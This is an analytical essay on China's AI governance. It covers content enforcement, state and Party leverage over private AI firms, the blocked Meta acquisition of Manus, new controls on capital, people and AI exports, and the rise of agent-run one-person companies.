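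The accountant has weaker protection from bad output than the CAC does. Under the 2023 rules, the company is responsible to regulators as the producer of whatever its chatbot writes, so the CAC can act on a forbidden sentence about the Party without first sending a notice and waiting. The difference suggests that protecting individuals is a real aim but a lower priority than protecting the state, and that regulators compromise on it sooner when growth is at stake.

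### The 2026 campaign

The CAC also enforces rules against deception by removing content on a large scale. By early September, its 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign covered false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people, and content that infringes minors' rights. The CAC's published examples included accounts that used face- and voice-swapping to pose as public figures, and sites whose AI characters produced sexually explicit material.

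Regulators do spend time on harms to users, which counts against the idea that the protective rules are just for show. But the total of 5.61 million items is not broken down by type of harm. The campaign was mainly consumer protection if most of the items were fake doctors and fake relatives asking for money, and mainly information control if most were rumours about officials. Both could count as "false information". The CAC chose the examples and had little reason to pick controversial ones.

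The total also doesn't measure whether anyone was safer. Removals rise when censors work harder, but also when people make more fakes. Deleting a recording of a cloned voice doesn't help someone who has already lost their savings to it, and the figures don't cover money recovered or scams prevented.

Some of the review systems that platforms use to find scams could also find forbidden political videos. During the campaign, Beijing officials had platforms improve their detection of new variants of banned material, and large platforms expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices.

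### How much society shapes the rules

In *State, Society, and Market*, Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu argue that companies and ordinary people shape China's AI rules together with the state, so the Party's wish to survive does not fully explain them. They draw on two case studies, one on the protection of minors and one on content regulation.

Chen and Xu describe two decades of efforts to stop children from becoming addicted, beginning with online games in 2005. Parents wanted limits, and companies helped design them. Tencent and the video company Kuaishou worked with universities on 2022 guidelines for AI apps used by children. ByteDance put verified users under 14 into a mode that limits them to 40 minutes a day and blocks use at night. Chen and Xu reason that not knowing how long a 12-year-old spends with a chatbot does not endanger the regime, and that China acted "because many in Chinese society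 wanted it done".

They point out that Chinese content rules restrict illegal material and also "undesirable" material such as gore, clickbait and dangerous stunts. In 2016, Beijing's internet regulator penalised a news outlet for a headline predicting that China would be an unrivalled cyber power by 2050. A propaganda official might have liked that headline, so the penalty suggests some concern with exaggeration itself.

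Chen and Xu's other main example is a blogger who claimed in 2024 to have found a Chinese pupil's homework in a Paris restaurant. Journalists and internet users searched for the pupil, who didn't exist. The police punished the blogger for spreading rumours, and the big platforms then banned her permanently, although her accounts had earned an estimated 20 million yuan a year or more. They attribute the severity of the ban to public dislike of fakery and to advertisers who didn't want their products associated with it.

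They offer too little evidence of what the public wants to support their argument. They cite no opinion poll. They rely on China Daily, a state newspaper, for parents' views on gaming limits, and also refer to research that found support for ByteDance's youth mode among parents who couldn't control their children's online habits. Polls would help. People might hide their real opinions of government policy from a pollster, but they probably have less reason to do so about children's screen time.

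Voluntary action by companies is also hard to distinguish from obedience. ByteDance introduced its limits in 2021, during the government's crackdown on big platforms, when a company had good reason to offer restrictions before officials demanded them. The platforms may likewise have banned the blogger to satisfy the police. The companion rules fit the account only in part. Parents may well have wanted them, but Singer and Sheehan give a larger role to experts reading about American lawsuits, and the users who complained most loudly didn't get their companions back.

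The main reply to Chen and Xu is that responding to the public also helps the Party. A government without competitive elections still benefits when parents feel it is on their side, and protecting children is an easy way to earn their support. Chen and Xu know this argument and object that no rule could count against it, because its supporters can treat harsh rules as evidence that the Party wants control and kind rules as evidence that it wants to be popular.

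They are right about that, but the two explanations are compatible. Elected politicians also protect consumers partly to stay in power, and few people would call their consumer laws a pretext. An official can want to prevent suicides and also know that preventing them is popular. Protecting users can be a real motive for a particular rule even if the Party's leaders care about public opinion only because they want the Party to survive.

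The same system can serve both user protection and political aims. Chen and Xu acknowledge that age checks depend on a national identity system that the state may have built partly for political purposes. Without it, a Chinese child could get past an age limit as easily as a child elsewhere who clicks a button claiming to be 18.

Cases where protecting users would hurt the Party are a more useful test. Chinese regulators seem to take deception seriously when the Party has no version of events to defend. They punish false information about homework, medicine and celebrities. But when a Chinese model describes the tanks in Beijing in 1989 as a military parade, it also deceives its user, and the company is much more likely to get into trouble for an accurate answer than for this one.

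## Party and state control over private AI firms

Many observers think China regulates technology firms partly to stop any private company from becoming a centre of power independent of the Party, even one that censors thoroughly and treats its users fairly. Such power could come from a company's money, its data on hundreds of millions of people, or a founder whom the public admires more than officials.

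The Party's desire to control private firms is distinct from ordinary economic regulation, though the two are easy to confuse. Antitrust law protects customers and rival firms from a dominant company, and financial regulation keeps one lender's losses from spreading. Content control concerns what people can read, whoever publishes it. Suppose a payments company charges fair prices, holds plenty of capital and publishes nothing. Regulators in all these fields should have no objection to it. The Party might still worry if the company knew more than the government about how people spend their money, and if its founder mocked officials in public. Officials would then care most about who appoints the managers and whether the founder keeps quiet.

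### Party cells and golden shares

The Party's constitution requires a workplace with at least three full Party members to form a Party organisation, often called a cell, and company law obliges firms to let it operate. The Party committee in a state-owned company discusses and decides major business matters, but a private company's cell has no such formal power. Its members are employees who study Party documents, recruit colleagues and answer to the local Party committee. The cell gives the Party a source of information inside the company and gives managers a way to contact officials.

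Companies sometimes expand Party-building to show loyalty. In April 2018, after regulators shut down ByteDance's popular joke app, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised more Party-building among the staff and more content reviewers. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's Party cell has changed a business decision. Few of the industry's leaders are Party members. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by the corporate data vendor WireScreen, counts seven members on a 2025 list of 52 people leading Chinese AI, and only one of the seven is a chief executive.

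A golden share is a small stake with special rights. Other governments use them too, increasingly to keep a say in companies involved in cross-border mergers, according to Caixin's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026). In China, the Party proposed them in 2013 for state media companies taking outside money. Sayari (2026), a data vendor, thinks Xi wanted media firms to grow with private and foreign capital while the state kept some influence, and probably did not intend at first to limit private companies.

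Suppose a state fund owns 10 of a company's 1,000 shares. The other shareholders could normally outvote it by 990 to 10 on the choice of a new chief editor. If the company's articles of association require the fund's consent to the appointment, however, the fund can block it alone. It still can't pick the editor or block decisions that don't require its consent. Sayari advertises its research with the claim that 1% ownership brings "100% veto power", which is too sweeping.

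Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, report that a fund controlled by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has bought small stakes, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. In 2021 a company that the same fund part-owns bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Because the CAC is behind these purchases and the idea came from the media industry, golden shares are probably at least as much about controlling information as about the power of big companies.

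### State money

Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to a PitchBook count in Fortune (2026). Some of the state money filled a gap left by private investors, so the increase may not only reflect a state effort to buy into the industry. Chinese AI deals have been worth about $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, less than half of the 2021 peak. The Trump administration also reportedly discussed buying government stakes in OpenAI and other AI companies, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*.

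State holdings can be hard to see. WireScreen traced 18.1% of the Beijing company behind Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, to 18 government bodies. The national pension fund had the largest share, 7.4%. None of the 18 appears on the company's register because they invested through funds or partnerships. If a city supplied half the money in a fund that owned 10% of the company, for example, WireScreen would credit the city with 5%.

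That 18.1% is a poor measure of control, because a fund's manager usually casts its votes, and a pension fund and a district office may want quite different things from Moonshot. The founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8%. But the state's presence has been growing. Yicai Global (2026) reported in May that Moonshot's new investors included the Beijing AI Industry Fund and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company.

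DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, is a clearer example of the difference between investing in a firm and having a vote in it. Most investors reportedly had to invest through a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The only exception was the national AI fund, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report that Reuters could not verify. The fund reportedly invested directly, kept its votes and can sell at any time.

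WireScreen calculates the fund's stake at 0.28% and Liang's at 81.6%, so the fund would lose any ordinary vote that he opposed. Still, Liang was apparently able to impose strict terms on Tencent but not on the state. By late November DeepSeek had raised nearly $16 billion more, partly from powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the investors on record include China Mobile and China Telecom.

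### Contracts, permits and penalties

Government agencies also influence AI firms as customers, particularly in policing and city management. One Shanghai district asked bidders for a system that could process 96 video streams at once and recognise faces and vehicles with at least 99% accuracy. A company that wants the contract has to assign engineers to meet those requirements. Relying on such customers is also risky. Revenue at SenseTime, a facial recognition company, fell 10.6% in 2023, which Cheng and Lim attribute to fewer smart-city projects and unpaid public contracts.

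Permits give officials more direct control over firms. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market by prolonging its filing, and other regulators can hold back cars in the same way. In 2025, carmakers were preparing to mass-produce vehicles with more advanced autonomous driving when a Xiaomi car in assisted-driving mode crashed and killed three students. The Star reports that regulators then slowed approvals for the new vehicles. Safety concerns are enough to explain that delay, so the existence of a permit system is weak evidence that officials want to subdue companies.

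Officials can also summon executives for a talk (*yuetan*), tell them what is wrong and expect them to fix it. This is quicker than a fine, which requires evidence that the company broke a law. Because a summons is usually not a formal penalty, the company also has little to appeal against.

### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Chinese officials used most of these tools against the country's largest technology companies within two years. The campaign began with Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate, which was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history.

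| Date | What happened | Official ground |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 | Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticises financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai | None |
| 2 November 2020 | Financial regulators summon Ma and Ant's managers, and publish draft rules on online lending | Financial risk |
| 3 November 2020 | The Shanghai exchange suspends Ant's listing two days before trading is due to start | Changes in regulation |
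| 24 December 2020 | The market regulator announces an investigation of Alibaba | Monopoly |
| 10 April 2021 | The market regulator fines Alibaba $2.8 billion | Monopoly |
| 2 July 2021 | The CAC opens its review of DiDi | Data and national security |
| July 2021 | The leadership bans for-profit tutoring in core school subjects | Burdens on pupils and parents |
| October 2021 | The market regulator fines Meituan, a food delivery company, about $530 million | Monopoly |

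Ant did pose a financial risk. It arranged loans to consumers but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, while banks and other investors carried the rest. Ant earned fees on the full amount but bore little of the loss if borrowers defaulted, so it had a reason to approve too many of them. The draft rules would have made it fund at least 30% of the loans it made jointly with banks.

Financial risk makes the timing harder to explain. The securities regulator knew Ant's business model when it cleared the listing in October, a few days before Ma's speech, and Ant's loans were no riskier when the listing was halted two weeks later. Perhaps officials had long wanted stricter rules for financial reasons, and Ma's loss of political protection affected only when they could impose them.

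The monopoly case against Alibaba was also sound. Since 2015 Alibaba had pressed merchants not to open shops on rival sites, and the fine, 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, was well below the legal maximum of 10%. Meituan's later fine for similar conduct suggests that the regulator was doing more than punishing Ma. But China had an antitrust law from 2008, and merchants complained about Alibaba for years before regulators used that law against the company. Antitrust also doesn't explain the action against DiDi, which was based on data security, and data security doesn't explain the action against Ant.

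Political rivalry is another candidate. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Ant's less visible investors included people tied to political families who could challenge Xi. One was Boyu Capital, an investment firm co-founded by a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin. This might help explain the Ant decision, but it hardly explains a fine for a food delivery company or a ban on tutoring. Boyu has since appeared among the investors in DeepSeek's second round, according to Yicai Global, so it is not shut out of the most sensitive technology deals. (Jiang's death in 2022 may have made such ties less threatening.)

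A wish to make private companies less independent better explains the breadth of the campaign. Singer and Sheehan note that state entities gained board seats in some companies during the crackdown, which they connect with Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months, and in January 2023 he gave up control of Ant. The companies survived and their best-known founder fell silent, roughly the outcome that a leader worried about rival centres of power would want. The tutoring ban fits this explanation less well, because tutoring firms had little political influence.

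Each agency was probably pursuing a real problem, and the leadership probably let them all act at once because it wanted the big platforms to be less independent. This is an inference from the sequence of events, since the leaders' discussions are secret. Several years of neglected antitrust enforcement could also have produced a burst of cases.

### The entrepreneurs return

By the end of 2022 the economy was weak and the leadership was promising to support platform companies. DiDi could register new users again in January 2023. In February 2025 Xi held a televised meeting with business leaders. Ma and DeepSeek's Liang were in the audience, but Ma was not among the six entrepreneurs who spoke.

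A law on the private economy followed in May 2025. In keeping with the leaders' change of tone, it promises private firms equal treatment and restricts arbitrary fines. But the leaders kept their means of control, and the law also directs Party organisations inside these firms to provide political guidance.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that regulators are now more restrained because of the crackdown. It scared off investors and discouraged people from starting consumer technology companies, so officials have seen the damage harsh regulation can do. She describes the result as strict control of information alongside rules that are otherwise friendly to industry.

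### Subsidies instead of orders

Cheng and Lim, law scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore, reject the view that AI firms take orders from Beijing. They examine the state as an investor, regulator and buyer, using company documents, government contracts and a few interviews.

According to one study, the state owns an average of only 6.17% of the 15 companies it has named "AI national champions", and has no stake in ten of them. Where it does invest, it may accept limits. When a China Mobile subsidiary bought 15% of iFlytek, a voice recognition company, it got a board seat and a place on a new strategy committee, but agreed not to buy more shares without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

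The average understates the state's reach because it mostly counts shares in parent companies. Tencent scores zero, although Cheng and Lim describe a state stake in one of its subsidiaries. They also leave out Party cells.

Local governments, which carry out much of China's AI policy, steer companies mainly with money. Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training models and another 200 million for putting AI to use. Guizhou, a poor inland province, attracts data centres with cheap electricity and land. Local officials do this because their promotion depends partly on growth and on success in fields that the central government favours. An AI company can therefore use one city's offer to seek better terms from another.

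Local officials may also allow what national rules don't yet cover. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis commercially, though China had no national law on who was liable if a taxi hit someone. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them there, and one had collided with a pedestrian. The online retailer JD.com similarly tested delivery drones across Shaanxi province in 2017, a year before the national aviation regulator gave it a formal role.

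Some researchers have found that companies innovate more after winning police contracts, and suggest that surveillance data from these contracts helps them improve their commercial products. Cheng and Lim read some of the contracts and found strict limits on data. Yitu, which supplied facial recognition to railway police, had to hand over the source code of everything it built for them, keep no copies and delete the police's data. Huawei must pay Sichuan province 30% of the value of a cloud contract if it fails to return and destroy information when the contract ends. Cheng and Lim think companies patent more because they receive government money and adapt their products to what agencies ask for.

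These contracts show what companies promised, and Cheng and Lim accept that some companies may receive data informally. Their evidence that firms often prefer other sources is thin. It includes an interview with a chip engineer, who said companies would rather not risk breaking the law, and a SenseTime patent for generating artificial faces. The patent's filing date is 2009, five years before SenseTime was founded. DeepSeek trains on public web data, but a chatbot developer would have little use for police video anyway.

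Strict data contracts also fit fairly well with a desire to control private firms, because a government that feared powerful private companies would have good reason to keep its data from them.

The study is evidence against the idea that Beijing directs AI companies day to day, but it is much weaker evidence that they are independent. Its best examples of flexibility are taxis and drones, where local officials had something to gain and the Party's authority was not at issue. A city can loosen the terms of Baidu's driving permit, but it has no power to relax censorship about Tiananmen. In 2020, Ant's good connections and approved listing did not protect it once the central government turned against it.

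Zhang, by contrast, argues that the government lacks a strong commitment to regulating the AI industry because it is also an investor, supplier and customer in it. In Zhang's view, state ownership can weaken regulation, since a strict rule may reduce the value of the government's own shares.

### What companies gain, and what they can change

Companies have commercial reasons to stay close to the state. A Beijing researcher told China Daily (2026) that state investors increasingly bring computing power, data and industrial connections as well as capital. These resources are valuable to a developer short of advanced chips. Firms also work to stay on good terms with officials. Cheng and Lim cite a study of data from 2007 to 2018 that found Chinese companies spent more on entertainment and donations when local leaders changed.

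Companies also use their political connections to lobby. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, used his seat on China's top political advisory body to propose policies that would speed up the commercial use of self-driving cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of the national legislature, many of them about the digital economy. The Party can withdraw the honour of a seat, so entrepreneurs who hold one also have a reason to be careful in public.

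Much of the useful lobbying happens while a rule is still a draft. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told The Star that some influential technology companies have got policies changed at that stage. Companies also help write technical standards. iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei have sat on national AI standards committees, where a company can argue for requirements that its products already meet.

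Chinese companies have been fairly free to set their own policies on the most severe risks from advanced AI, which matter a great deal elsewhere. Singer and Sheehan think this may be changing. DeepSeek's success brought AI developers money and access to senior leaders, but also closer attention from the Party, including travel limits on some DeepSeek staff. A company under such scrutiny may hesitate to adopt a safety policy that departs from what it believes officials want, even if no rule forbids it.

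## Keeping AI technology, money and experts in China

The travel limits on DeepSeek's staff are probably meant to keep experts in China as well as to keep the company obedient. An engineer who flies to a conference in San Francisco doesn't challenge the Party, but she may get a job offer from an American competitor or decide not to return.

Chinese leaders treat advanced AI as a strategic asset in a contest with the United States, and some of their rules aim to keep foreigners from acquiring it. Dylan Loh, a scholar quoted in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), said Beijing wants to stop talent, technology, data and capital from leaking abroad.

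Officials describe keeping AI technology, money and experts in China as "security", the word they also use for preventing unrest, but the two aims can call for opposite policies. A government that feared unrest would be glad to see a troublesome company emigrate, while one that wanted to retain AI would worry most about losing its best companies, even if their politics were harmless. The two aims also fall to different agencies. The CAC leads on content, while the planning ministry (the NDRC) and the commerce ministry run most of the controls on what leaves the country.

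### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent for tasks such as market research, coding and data analysis. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect, founded in April 2022, developed the early version, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. Around 2023 the business added a Singapore company. When Manus launched in March 2025, Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) by the law firm O'Melveny.

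That spring Manus raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. In the middle of the year it moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) attributes the move partly to American restrictions on investment and partly to a wish to reach global markets. By December Manus had 105 employees and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

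On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, which the press put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Ten days later China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer, data and investment abroad.

In March 2026 officials called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings. Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that they could not leave China afterwards. The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as advice rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

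On 27 April the NDRC announced that the office reviewing foreign investment for security risks had prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Meta had completed the purchase four months earlier and had already integrated Manus into its operations. O'Melveny says China had never used these review powers to unwind a completed deal.

The published decision is one sentence long and gives no reasons, so lawyers have had to infer the legal basis. Chinese law defines foreign investment as activity within China, which seems to exclude an American company buying a Singaporean one, but the definition includes investing "indirectly". Companies must also file for review when a foreigner gains "actual control" of a business in key technologies. On Chambers' reading, officials saw Manus as one continuous project that began in Beijing, whichever company owned it later. The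 decision's wording supports this, because it refers to the "Manus project" and doesn't name the Singapore company. The decision doesn't explain how strong a link with China has to be for the rules to apply, and the companies have no right of appeal.

Other laws would have been less useful to officials. O'Melveny points out that export controls and data rules don't let regulators reverse a change of ownership, and that a merger case would have required them to produce evidence of harm to competition and publish their reasons. The export catalogue may not have covered Manus anyway, because the entry on technologies such as speech recognition and AI interfaces applied only to those designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages.

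State-linked media gave the reasons that the decision left out. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* translates a commentary in which an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused Manus of developing its product with Chinese resources and then repackaging itself as Singaporean to get around Chinese rules. A lawyer, Shen Ziying, told the account that such deals put technology, talent and data at risk, and that the companies should have filed for review. According to Asia Times, other commentators called the move "Singapore washing" and stressed that Beijing still supported ordinary expansion abroad.

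The wish to deter other companies seems to explain the drastic order against Manus better than the company's value alone. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a commerce ministry institute, warned that more companies might take the same route if the state let this one through. Zhou also described Manus on state television as a kind of manager that splits a task into parts and assigns them to different language models. Such a product is useful, but probably easier to replace than a leading model.

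The decision may have had other motives. Ren (2026), in *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora's Box Manus Opened*, compares it with the halting of Ant's listing, which would make it another warning to entrepreneurs. But officials took no public action against Manus for about half a year after it moved to Singapore, and stepped in once an American buyer appeared. That timing fits a wish to keep AI technology, money and experts in China better than a general wish to discipline founders. The order also came a few weeks before a planned summit between Xi and Donald Trump, so it may have been useful in bargaining, though the review had begun in January.

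On 11 August Manus said it would become independent again and delete data that some users had generated since it joined Meta, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) reports that it was operating under its original founding team by 2 September. Reuters had reported in July that Tencent was in talks to become its largest shareholder, which would give a Chinese company substantial influence over Manus. Unwinding the deal can't remove any knowledge Meta's engineers gained while Meta owned Manus.

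### Money leaving China

Five weeks after the Manus order, the State Council published a regulation on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The official notice, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026), lists promoting investment abroad and safeguarding national security among the regulation's aims. The regulation applies to companies and resident individuals in every industry.

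Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* reproduces the articles most relevant to AI in Chinese and English. Article 13 bars investors from moving restricted technology abroad without permission, and sending staff, giving technical guidance or arranging training can count as moving it. Article 15 provides for security reviews of investments abroad and of later transfers of the assets involved.

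Suppose a founder in Beijing sets up a company in Singapore and sends engineers there to teach new staff how her system works. If the system includes restricted technology, she needs a licence even though she has sold nothing and sent no files. If she later sells the Singapore company to an American buyer, officials can review the sale under Article 15. Morrison Foerster expects such "offshore washing" to become hard to sustain because the regulation can cover deals made entirely abroad, wherever the companies are registered.

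The fines are small. An investor who makes a prohibited investment of 100 million yuan and refuses an order to stop would pay between 500,000 and 1 million yuan, or 0.5% to 1% of the investment. (The English translation gives 5% to 10%, but the Chinese text gives 5 to 10 thousandths.) Officials can also confiscate unlawful gains, order the investor to sell the shares and ban further investment abroad for one to three years, which would hurt a founder far more.

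China's securities regulator has also tightened its treatment of "red chips", Chinese businesses that list abroad through an offshore holding company, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). These structures make it easier for foreign investors to buy stakes and eventually sell them.

### People leaving China

A State Council regulation on exit and entry took effect on 15 September 2026. The table lists which Chinese citizens Article 4 allows officials to stop from leaving, based on the text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

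| Who may be stopped | Who decides | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| People who have served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years |
| People who broke the law abroad in ways that harm national security and interests | A central government department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after their return |
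| People who violate export controls or rules on technology transfer in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central department | No limit stated |

The third row matters most for AI. Officials must normally tell the person in writing why they have imposed a ban and how to challenge it, but Article 6 lets them say nothing if an explanation could affect national security or a criminal investigation. An engineer might therefore learn of an open-ended ban at the airport and never hear the reason.

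Article 4 names no industry, and expertise alone isn't a ground for a ban, since the person must have violated a rule. Prior, however, writes that the rules specifically target people who work in batteries, rare earths and AI. In *841 号令深度解读* (2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, Song and Guan stress that the regulation doesn't introduce a general requirement for permission to leave. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises on export controls, reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear legal basis for bans like the one reported in the Manus case even where nobody has broken an export rule, but the wording of the technology clause doesn't support that reading.

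Informal limits seem to go further than the regulation, and those at DeepSeek predate it. Prior cites a Bloomberg report that leading researchers, founders and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek need government approval to travel abroad, and a report in The Information that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. This is good evidence that officials want to keep experts in the country, because a government worried only about illegal transfers would have little reason to restrict everyone senior, whether or not they had broken a rule.

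Evidence about DeepSeek's investors is weaker. DeepSeek's founder reportedly set the strict terms of its June 2026 funding round, so they don't show that officials were keeping foreign money out.

### From access to exports

In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had discussed curbing foreign access to China's most advanced models, in meetings that included Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Officials also considered limiting foreign funding of start-ups and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology. The Straits Times carried the story as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), which added that concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the push to protect Chinese ones.

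The government proposed narrower rules on 16 October, when it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying abroad a model that contains restricted technology, but exempts access through an application programming interface (API). An API lets a customer's software send questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

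A Brazilian bank that uses DeepSeek through an API receives answers but never holds the model, and DeepSeek can cut it off. If the bank downloads the weights instead, it can run and modify the model for as long as it likes. Exempting APIs therefore lets China earn money from its models abroad while keeping the technology. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the state-linked account that had defended the Manus decision confirmed that websites and mobile apps would be exempt too.

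A government that put keeping AI technology in China first would stop developers from publishing model weights, because any American laboratory can download them. Yet on 22 October the same account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, and that AI companies could carry on their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also available to download that week.

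Officials seem willing to let some technology leave China in exchange for users abroad, provided that they know about it first. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), companies must register certain exports in advance while the final catalogue is pending, which gives officials a chance to object to a future model. The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. Fear of cyberattacks may have motivated those clauses as much as commercial rivalry did.

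The draft catalogue could also make the summer's regulations much stronger. Article 13 and the exit ban on technology grounds both depend on what the state restricts, and the existing catalogue covered little general-purpose AI. A longer list would let officials forbid more transfers and stop people from leaving the country over more kinds of violations. The July talks on foreign funding of start-ups don't seem to have produced a public rule.

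### Costs and the American comparison

Controls on leaving affect only people who start in China. Manus's team moved after about three years of work there, but the next team may leave before it has built anything. Leaving early is more tempting because it is unclear how much of a link with China is enough for the controls to apply, so a founder who stays even briefly can't be sure of being free to sell later. China could then lose the whole company instead of just the proceeds of its sale.

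Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, expects limits on skilled workers to do more damage than limits on capital. "You cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane," she told the German broadcaster DW, as quoted by Prior. She also thinks the prospect of an indefinite ban will put people off jobs overseas. That would make it harder for Chinese companies to expand abroad, which the government says it wants them to do.

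Foreign investors also have a reason to hold back, since they need to be able to sell their shares eventually. Ren approves of the Manus decision but writes that it shocked the venture capital world, and O'Melveny expects it to discourage cross-border AI deals. Still, American limits had already made it harder for American funds to invest in Chinese AI, so China's new rules are not the only cause of the missing investment. DeepSeek's later fundraising also suggests that the best-known companies can raise plenty of capital at home, though small start-ups may find it harder.

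Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks the controls reveal worry about a weak economy and could speed up the outflow of money they are meant to stop. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that about $1 trillion left China in 2025, the most since records began in 2006. That outflow could also explain the summer's regulations, which cover every industry. The Manus order and the draft AI catalogue are better evidence that officials want to keep AI in particular in China.

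No harm to open models has appeared yet. Developers released or registered several in the week after the draft catalogue, but the final version could still lead companies to hold back their best work.

Chinese commentators reply that the United States, the European Union and Japan also review foreign investment for security risks. In a similar case, the United States forced TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American business, and ByteDance's stake fell below 20% in early 2026. Geopolitechs notes that the US government said almost nothing about the Manus order, perhaps because some American officials had also disliked the deal.

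The comparison is fair on motive, since both governments have put national security ahead of a company's freedom to choose its owner, but it is weaker on procedure. Congress published its reasons for acting against TikTok, and the company argued its case up to the Supreme Court, which ruled against it unanimously. Manus received a one-sentence decision with no right of appeal. None of the four American legal measures against TikTok that Chambers lists restricted its executives' travel.

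## Businesses run by AI agents, and the jobs they replace

Manus, the product that China would not let Meta keep, is an AI agent. Agents can now do much of the work of a small company, so one person can run a business without a staff. Chinese officials promote these one-person companies as a source of work, although the same software may leave fewer jobs for everyone else. These companies are also awkward to control, because many of the state's usual methods depend on a firm having managers and employees.

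### One-person companies

Zhang Qianchao runs a business in the eastern city of Hangzhou that sells baseball caps abroad. He had planned to hire a team but instead uses 80 AI agents, according to Xinhua's *One-person companies gain ground as AI reshapes entrepreneurship in China* (2026). The agents follow trends on foreign social media, design caps and answer customers' questions. Zhang had never worked in cross-border trade, yet he set up the business in two months and can now produce more than 2,000 new designs a month.

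Owners like him can join support communities, which introduce them to customers and sometimes help with registration. China had about 90 of these communities in March 2026 and more than 800 by the end of August, in 94 cities. In Chongqing, one community got four large companies to split their projects into small assignments. Gao Ming, who had spent 16 years at an internet company, won four of them, worth about 300,000 yuan in total.

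The number of communities reflects official enthusiasm more than business success. More than 20 provincial-level regions have begun supporting one-person companies, some with subsidies for computing power. A city can open a community before its members have any customers. In a Hangzhou community's survey of more than 1,500 entrepreneurs, 52.4% were still testing whether their product had a market.

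China Daily's *One-person companies rise in popularity, gain policy support* (2026) reports that China had more than 16 million one-person limited companies in June 2025, or 27.4% of all enterprises. This legal category covers limited companies with a single shareholder. Such a company may employ fifty people and use no AI, so the figure doesn't show how many businesses AI agents run.

### OpenClaw

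Interest in agents grew quickly in early 2026, when an open-source agent platform called OpenClaw went viral in China. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) explains how it works. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and sends each request to a language model, usually over the internet. The model splits the request into steps. OpenClaw then carries them out by opening a browser, calling other software or changing files, and reports the results to the model, which decides what to do next. OpenClaw can keep working while the user is offline, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WeChat.

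None of these abilities was new, but people had needed an engineer to put them together. With some guidance, a non-technical user could install OpenClaw in under an hour. Developers and small businesses adopted it first, and cloud companies and local governments soon became involved. China Briefing attributes the speed of adoption mainly to low prices for using models, competition among cloud companies and official support for AI.

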